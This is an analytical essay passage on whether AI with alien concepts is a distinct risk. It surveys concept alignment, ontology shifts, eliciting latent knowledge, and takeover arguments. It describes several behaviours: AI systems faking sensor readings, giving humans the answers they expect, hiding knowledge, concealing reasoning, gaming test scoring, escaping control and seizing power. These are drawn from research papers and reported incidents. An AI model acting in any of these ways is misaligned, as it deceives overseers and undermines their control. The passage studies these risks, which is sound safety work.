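A self-driving Uber killed a jaywalking pedestrian. According to *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024), the car did not recognize that someone might cross a street away from a crosswalk. An instruction to avoid pedestrians would not have saved her, because the car's concept of a pedestrian excluded her. The paper also mentions a network that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A machine with that concept, if told to keep wolves away from sheep, would raise the alarm at snowy fields and miss a wolf standing on grass.

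Neither concept is hard for people to understand. The danger was that people assumed the machine used a word with the same meaning they did.

In the extreme case, a machine is given Asimov's first law but has no concept of harm at all. Cappelen and Dever conclude that engineers need to settle whether a machine shares human concepts before they can think about aligning it. They propose a form of bridging, restating the law using one of the machine's own concepts that depends on human flourishing. To find a suitable concept, engineers could also consider what role the difference between flourishing and wretched lives plays for people.

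Suppose a machine that manages a city's water supply has a concept whose value closely tracks the number of people in hospital, and engineers tell it to keep that value low. The concept could be about illness or only about occupied beds. If it is only about beds, the machine could obey by making the hospitals hard to reach. The engineers could test which it is by checking the value during a hospital strike. If it stayed high while the beds were empty, the concept probably had more to do with illness.

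Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about harm and sort everyday things much as people do, which gives some reason for optimism. A machine that learned mainly from its own experiments would be more worrying. Even a language model could classify ordinary harms as people do but differ on unusual ones, since agreement on broad categories need not extend to finer ones.

### Goals that stop making sense

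An instruction that a machine understands today could lose its meaning later. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since the machine only has to count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build a machine to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and the machine can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating those results. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation,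 and it is unclear what it would do in our world.

The sensible response would be for the machine to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a formula for it. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the machine's camera shows, but the machine could then meet that goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

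Even sensible rebinding raises questions that the old goal didn't answer. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. A goal defined without the concept of neutrons could not specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The article compares this to how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that people value in one another but lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those abilities is also deciding how to treat chimpanzees.

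A general procedure for translating goals came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The programmers give each state $o$ in the agent's old model a value $U_0(o)$. When the agent adopts a new model, it works out how likely each new state $s$ is to correspond to each old state, written $\phi(o \mid s)$. The value of the new state is then the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

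To choose these probabilities, the agent also constructs a second map, from old states to new ones. It looks for the pair of maps that lets it use either model in place of the other with as little error as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent's sensors will show.

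In the paper's test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and everywhere else was worth 0, as most people would expect. But the program also got stuck on other solutions that small changes could not improve. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The method handles only models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

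The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose a medical machine's old model has two states, "healthy", worth 1, and "ill", worth 0. Its new model has three, which correspond to "healthy" with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the others are worth 0.5 and 0.1. These probabilities might be based on how patients feel now, but it would be just as reasonable to base them on how healthy they will be in ten years.

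| New state | Value based on how patients feel now | Value based on their health in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Feels well but has a slow, fatal disease | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Has a mild, permanent illness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feels dreadful but will soon recover fully from flu | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A drug might cure flu overnight but cause the slow disease. On the first mapping, giving it to a flu patient raises the patient's value from 0.1 to 0.9, so the machine should prescribe it. On the second, the drug lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.1. The old goal gives no basis for choosing between these mappings, because in the old model people who felt well were well. De Blanc's procedure adds up errors about sensor readings and errors about the effects of actions, so which mapping it selects could depend on an incidental detail, such as how many actions the model lists.

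Any doctor could tell the machine not to prescribe the drug, so this kind of failure can happen even when people can grasp the ideas involved. It requires only that the machine revise its model after people have set its goal, and not ask them what they meant. The obvious remedy is to have the machine ask its programmers, but *Ontology identification* warns that its idea of a programmer might break down in the same way as its idea of carbon.

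A machine that thinks at several levels at once seems unlikely to lose its goal completely. According to the article, a practical machine would think about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Jewellers went on selling diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, and the evidence for a new theory usually shows how the old objects fit into it. Mistakes about cases like carbon-14 or the slow disease seem more likely. These could come early, since according to the article trouble would start as soon as a machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovers new physics.

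*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers locking a machine's ontology so that these shifts can't happen. But a machine that could never recognise a new kind of thing might not learn much. Today's language models have no list of states with values attached, so engineers could not apply de Blanc's procedure to them directly, even if it worked for large models.

### Options that people cannot evaluate

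Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could have thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by imagining that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He tells the story through a series of memoirs by the humans.

In one memoir, the humans do only jobs that the ants understand. They spear anteaters and build bridges for the colonies. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans have no idea what to do because they have never studied disease.

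Another group of humans is free to act as it likes and gets great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the ant colonies in order to spear them. The anteaters eat some of the ants before they are killed. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. By contrast, readers can see the disaster coming in many stories about AI going wrong, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

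A third group of humans is allowed to study anything but to take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus breaks out, these humans lead infected ants away from the colony, which slows the spread. They know how an antifungal would work but aren't allowed to use one, and many colonies collapse.

The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has tried to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It concluded that they would want to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be very different from any real ant. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own view of what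 was good for them.

The ants therefore can't get the antifungal without losing control over what the humans do, because the antifungal depends on ideas that ants can't understand.

The harm in this dilemma comes from lifting the restriction. The restricted humans leave the ants no worse off than they would have been alone, and Conitzer allows that people might settle for a limited kind of help. But people would be tempted to lift the restriction if a machine offered to cure a disease that was killing them.

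People can also accept help that they don't understand by testing it. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna hospital wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and far fewer new mothers died. Few doctors then believed that germs cause disease, but hand-washing was familiar to them and they could count the deaths. People could likewise try a machine's strange proposal on a small scale and see what happened. This works for actions that people can reverse and whose effects appear quickly, but it would not work for a treatment that did its damage thirty years later or for something that can only be done once.

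The dilemma is permanent only if the gap between people and machines is as wide as the one between ants and people. Conitzer doubts that people could always understand AI with enough effort, partly because they still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But physicists use quantum theory to make accurate predictions, so people don't always need intuition to use or check an idea. Conitzer finds it more realistic that AI will be vastly better than people in some respects and not in others, and he thinks many current alignment methods make more sense for that case. If a machine's options were unfamiliar but understandable, people could study them and gradually allow more.

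### Answers that match what people already believe

People could fail to check a machine even if they fully understood each action it could take. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. A predictor within the system learns what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for a sequence that leads to a video people like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, while the video still looked perfect.

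To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account. So engineers might add a second part, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases where they knew the answer.

But two very different reporters would pass this training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports that it is in the robber's bag. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

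| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The robber failed | Yes | Yes |
| The robber took it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| The robber took it and faked the picture | No | Yes |

The engineers cannot train on the third kind of case, because they would give the wrong answer. Any mistakes they make in the simpler cases also lower the direct translator's score. If they mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator can match only 990.

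One proposed fix is to prefer simpler reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But a translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. Suppose a model of a person takes a million lines of code. If the predictor uses concepts like rooms and jewels, a translator might take only 100,000 lines, and a preference for simplicity would select it. But the translator might take ten million lines for a predictor that uses quantum fields, and then the same preference would select the human simulator.

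Christiano and colleagues don't think a difference over fundamental physics is very likely. They also describe a machine that makes long-term forecasts using principles of sociology that never refer to what individuals want. If such a machine advised a government, it might correctly forecast that a policy would bring stability. If someone then asked whether the citizens would be happy, its reporter might give only the answer an official would infer from the forecast. They worry most about messy differences, in which a network's calculations don't correspond to any concept that people would recognise.

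The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes the idea of comparing a world where the diamond is safe with one where it is gone but the camera shows the same picture. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn this reward by varying its answers for an irrelevant reason. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead describes looking for cases where the predictor expects to see the diamond for an unusual reason. This could expose tampering without fully translating the predictor's concepts, but a harmless new way of protecting the diamond might also look unusual.

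Recent experiments have had some success in uncovering knowledge that models hide. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Another language model then tried to discover the secret. It did best when using techniques that supply the first words of a reply and let the trained model continue. Tools for reading a model's internal workings also helped consistently, though less. The secrets were ordinary facts that the researchers had chosen, so the experiments don't show whether these techniques would work on knowledge held in unfamiliar concepts.

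*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find signs of truth and falsehood in a network's activity without telling the network which statements are true. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and including that quality in the model's input. People using the model could then ask it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking. This depends on the model learning what better evaluation means in general, including for evaluators better than any in its training.

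*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, is more pessimistic. It proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn, every "robustly capable" agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, some risk remains if it would make them in other situations. This second result means that honest answers cannot be guaranteed, but it does not show that dishonest ones are likely. A system that answered honestly 999 times in 1,000 would still be useful for many purposes, though perhaps not for guarding against a machine that was looking for the exception.

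This problem can arise even without ideas beyond human grasp. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing, and people could act if they were told it was. Unfamiliar concepts make it harder to build a reporter that would tell them the truth. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that a reporter that had worked well might suddenly fail when the machine developed new concepts. Reading the machine's written reasoning might not help either, since the machine could also have learned to write whatever people would find convincing.

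### Learning each other's concepts

Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines need shared concepts before they can have shared values. Their example is a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a tall glass and a wide one. The child will usually say that the tall glass has more, so the two may argue about who has been cheated even if both want to share fairly. Lecturing the child about selfishness would not address the disagreement, which is about how much juice each glass holds.

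One proposal is that machines should learn from sight, sound and touch as well as text, and that machines and people should correct misunderstandings in conversation. The aim is for people to talk to machines as effectively as they talk to one another. Research on child development could provide a standard. If it showed at what age children can recognise an apple, know how one feels and tastes, and use the word correctly, engineers could test a machine for the same abilities. Training that rewards good answers may not be enough, because nobody knows how much it changes the concepts behind those answers.

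Tests of this kind cannot prove that two concepts are the same. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits would not settle which. The difference could matter if a machine were built to maximise the number of gavagai, because it would count each rabbit once under the first meaning and many times under the second.

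Shared concepts would help most when people give a machine instructions. They would also make a direct translator easier to build, because less would need translating. They would help people define a machine's goals, but the machine might later revise its concepts, so engineers would have to keep checking. They would do little about options that people cannot evaluate, since a machine could have every human concept and thousands more. Engineers could prevent it from forming any non-human concepts, but Rane and colleagues accept that unusual solutions are often desirable when the aim is discovery.

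People could also learn the machine's concepts, as the grandmasters partly did with AlphaZero's. Ants that had learned what a fungus is could have approved the antifungal. But if a machine formed ten useful concepts a day and its overseers learned one a week, after a year it would have 3,650 and they would understand 52. They would need to learn more only when the machine wanted permission to do something that used concepts they didn't understand. But they would probably have to ask the machine which concepts those were, and they would need an answer that reflected what it knew.

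## Whether this makes advanced AI a distinct kind of risk

Premise 5 is that a powerful machine with ideas people could not follow would pose a kind of danger that other technologies do not. This is open to dispute, because people already run power grids and chemical plants that few of them understand, and a machine whose overseers fell behind might seem similar. "Kind" in the premise could refer to the cause of the harm, its scope or how hard it is to foresee.

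### Cause, scope and foresight

When a gun kills someone, either a person chose to fire it or it was an accident. A machine with aims of its own could also cause harm by carrying out a plan that no person had made. That would be a new kind of cause, but it does not require strange ideas. A machine whose only aim was to stay switched on would be more than a tool, even though its motive would be much like any animal's.

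The scope of the harm depends mainly on what the machine can do. Advanced AI might be able to kill everyone, but so could a large enough asteroid. Alien ideas would increase the scope only if they gave the machine new powers, such as a weapon based on physics unknown to humans.

The possibility of alien ideas matters most because it makes an AI's failures hard to foresee. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail because they know what each part does, but they could not do this for a machine that might act on ideas nobody has had. Other technologies have also done unforeseen harm. Manufacturers adopted CFCs for refrigerators around 1930 because the gases seemed safe, and chemists did not realise until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. But CFCs behaved the same way whether or not anyone was studying them, so chemists could test the theory and governments could restrict the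 gases. A machine that knew it was being studied might change its behaviour. The most distinctive risk therefore seems to be an agent whose plans people cannot foresee and which can also respond to their precautions.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) gives four reasons why AGI differs from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Scientists understand those weapons and their risks well. The weapons have narrow uses, which gives regulators a clear target. They do nothing until a person uses them. By contrast, an AGI with even fairly modest abilities might be able to keep improving itself.

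Only the point about scientific understanding has much to do with alien ideas. Minai adds that people and AGI would typically have no common framework in which to agree on values, "any more than humans do with other animals". That comparison may be too strong, since language models, unlike other animals, learn from human writing. His contrast with biological weapons is also less clear than it looks, because a released virus spreads and mutates without further help, though it cannot plan a way round a vaccine.

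### The second-species argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's short case for AI risk is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes the intuition, which he also expresses by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, works the argument out in detail. Intelligence lets people coordinate large societies and use advanced technology, which is why they control the world more than any other species does. If machines became better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and did not want to obey, humanity could lose the ability to shape its own future. Ngo defends the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

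- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and some of those goals will grow in scope.
- Their goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and engineers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
- The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

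None of this requires ideas beyond human understanding. People have wanted to rule the world for thousands of years, and a machine with that ambition would have goals that conflict with ours. But unfamiliar ideas make a conflict more likely, because engineers would find it harder to give human goals to a machine that lacked human concepts. They also affect whether the AIs could take control, which Ngo says depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. Machines that think in unfamiliar concepts would be less transparent, so people would get less warning.

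Ngo is most confident that people will build such machines and least confident that the machines will have large-scale goals. In his conclusion, he concedes that his arguments about goals may treat machines too much like people. He says humans came to dominate the planet through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive. Training may not give machines the drive that evolution gave us. The comparison with a species therefore works best if machines share that drive. A truly alien mind might not care about survival or power for their own sake, but, as Bostrom argued, it would probably have reasons to seek them as means to other goals.

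Ngo also borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare seriously, even if they doubted the message and had no idea whether the aliens were hostile. Ngo warns against using this to justify work on tiny probabilities. He thinks that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were much less than 1 percent, there would probably be some basic confusion in the arguments to clear up first.

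### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the comparison with a species, complaining that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides on the essay separate four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by everyone else. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor that runs on it is a product. He sees a big gap between the two, and says that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it will be useful. According to a summary from Aalborg University, the essay concludes that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions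 are enough to keep people in control. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

If they are right, alien ideas would have to go through the same slow stages as any others, and people would have years to notice problems. A hospital, for example, would not adopt a machine's reorganisation plan that nobody understood until regulators, insurers and staff had seen it work elsewhere.

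These stages may take very little time inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. AI research is also unusually digital, as 董 points out in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026). Researchers can run code at once and see the results quickly, whereas chemists and manufacturers have to wait for physical processes. AI could therefore become far more capable before most institutions had adapted to the previous version. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that capability is not power, and that even a brilliant machine would have to act through slow institutions. That reply is good if the machine waits for permission, but weaker if it breaks into computers, because break-ins do not require anyone to adopt a product.

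### Uneven abilities and a single threshold

Another objection is that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence lies on a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized", according to the outline of their essay quoted in Jonathan Stephens's post of the same title. If these critics are right, there may be no level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous.

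But the second-species argument does not need such a level. Ngo's underlying concern is the tasks that keep people in control, which presumably include hacking, persuasion and running large organisations. A machine that beat people at all of these would be a threat even if it was worse than them at other tasks, such as tying shoelaces. Researchers could measure the relevant abilities separately, without combining them into one score.

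Uneven abilities could even make the danger harder to foresee. Suppose a machine needed five abilities to escape human control, and it was superhuman at four but could not keep its own power supply running. People could still switch it off, so it might seem safe. An improvement in electrical maintenance would then give it the last ability it needed, but might look like progress on a minor test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people may miss what it is doing.

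### Corporations and markets

People have long lived with powerful systems that no single person understands. Nobody knows everything that goes into the price of cocoa, and the director of a multinational may be unable to explain how the company reached a decision. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on AGI treat it as a Philosopher's Stone that would dissolve human institutions. If AI is instead the same kind of system as markets and bureaucracies, its obscurity is not new.

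Markets also show that people can sometimes govern what they do not understand. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. But an automatic five-second pause in one futures market had helped to stop the fall, and its designers did not need to know what would cause a crash.

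Zvi responds in a heading in *AI #189* (2026), "Corporations Are Not Superintelligences". There are good reasons to agree. A corporation consists of people, so it can act only as fast as they can, and any of them can refuse an order or describe it to a court. Its strategy may be too complicated for one person to understand, but each step has an employee who understands it. A company staffed by AI agents might lack all these checks.

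The trading pause would also be less reliable against an opponent that wanted to get round it. Traders look for loopholes in financial rules, but regulators can hire former traders who think of the same ones. If a machine's concepts were unfamiliar, regulators might have nobody who could guess what it would try. The comparison with markets therefore works well for systems that are merely complicated, but less well for agents that have goals and think in unfamiliar ways.

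### Familiar aims

Perhaps the best objection to premise 5 is that alien ideas add little danger, because familiar aims are dangerous enough. *AI risk, new executive summary*, a LessWrong post from 2014, imagines an extremely powerful spam filter that could cut spam by killing all the spammers or shutting down the internet. The post says that an AI might be "an extremely alien mind" that would not interpret instructions as we do. But it adds that the filter might understand perfectly well that its makers did not want anyone killed, and have no motivation to respect their wishes. The filter would be equally dangerous whether it misunderstood its makers or disregarded them.

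In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside the bounds their developers had set. METR investigated one such incident and found that the apparent motive was to understand how the test was scored. Students have much the same motive when they try to work out what an examiner wants. Zvi had drawn a similar conclusion in *AI #178* when the news first came out, writing that the models "just want to complete tasks", even by means they know the user would not want.

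Paul Christiano takes this seriously as a route to catastrophe. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks an AI takeover would be roughly 50% likely if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he says any such number is subjective. He thinks the main things the agents in the incident lacked were a view of people as obstacles and an ambition to take over completely, neither of which would be an alien idea.

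Before the incident, Carlsmith observed in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs mostly misbehaved for reasons people could recognise, such as being helpful, finishing a task or perhaps staying in existence. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange goal, though he thought this could change fast.

This evidence probably understates how strange the motives are, because investigators can only describe a motive in terms they already have. It also comes from language models, which were trained on human writing. Still, it is the best evidence available, and it suggests that a machine does not need alien values to be dangerous.

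Unfamiliar ideas could still make such a machine harder to deal with. Carlsmith says that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. Suppose a machine has refused to deceive anyone in 10,000 tests. If its concept of deception is like ours, the tests are good evidence that it will refuse again. If its concept only happens to match ours in those tests, it might deceive people in the next situation without breaking its own rule.

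### How experts and official bodies state the case

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as one risk among several, alongside misuse and effects on work. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. A system with entirely ordinary ideas could meet this definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports growing attention to loss of control among policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic, including in several recent legal frameworks.

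*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes a more urgent case. Its co-authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI today. Companies could copy AI systems that do this research and run them in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these could help build even better successors.

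How fast this would go depends on the returns to research effort. If they are above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. 董 reports that the paper cites central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If similar returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper also acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration.

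Chan and colleagues fear that dangerous abilities would arrive faster than society could adapt, that superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control, and that a small lead in AI could give one company or country decisive power. The paper's summary bases these fears on speed, numbers and the loss of human oversight, not on alien ideas. But it does support premise 4, that people might be unable to predict, instruct or check a machine. If a year of research arrived every five weeks, reviewers would fall behind even if they could easily understand each paper.

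A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on its July 2025 workshop describes a disagreement about automated AI research. Some observers think it could make AI harder to understand and control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Experts who compare AI to aliens or a new species are often worried about something more familiar. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, the dangers Hinton described in his talk of that name were that AI systems would try to preserve themselves and gain power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that future AIs will be "harder to understand". But in a post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), he warns of a "new artificial species" that would obey "a tiny handful of people".

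### What each view would have people do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whether a criminal or an AI agent carried it out. They think countries can mostly adapt their existing regulators. The Aalborg summary points out that countries may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

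Chan and colleagues want auditors inside the leading AI companies, and reports on how much research AI does and which high-stakes decisions it influences. They also propose limiting how fast capabilities grow and being able to shut down dangerous experiments. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters. Resilience and better reporting make sense whether AI is a distinct kind of risk or a normal technology. People who hold these two views disagree more about limiting the pace of progress, which would delay useful inventions for little benefit if AI is a normal technology.

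Minai would give up on perfect control and aim for "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone finds an agent's behaviour acceptable almost all the time. People expect roughly this of well-behaved humans and trained animals. But people can survive an occasional dog bite, and behaving acceptably almost all the time might not be enough for a machine that could do irreversible harm.

Carlsmith wants engineers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, rather than AIs with perfect long-term goals. He compares this to image recognition, where a network can be reliable enough to use even though pictures that would not fool a person can fool it. An AI with somewhat alien motives might likewise be safe if those motives reliably led it to refuse to go rogue in the situations it actually met. He still thinks relying on this with AIs smarter than people is extremely dangerous, and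 would want to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

People who worry specifically about alien ideas have an extra reason to keep a machine's reasoning readable. The AI researcher Owain Evans says in his lecture slides that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to conceal bad intentions, while one rewarded only for its answers may start to reason in a strange dialect. He recommends preserving readable reasoning, even though some researchers are exploring methods with unreadable reasoning that might work better.

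The choice also affects what an auditor would need to do. An auditor could measure how much research an AI system was doing by counting its experiments. But to judge whether the research was safe, the auditor would have to understand why the system ran those experiments, or find some way to test its explanation.
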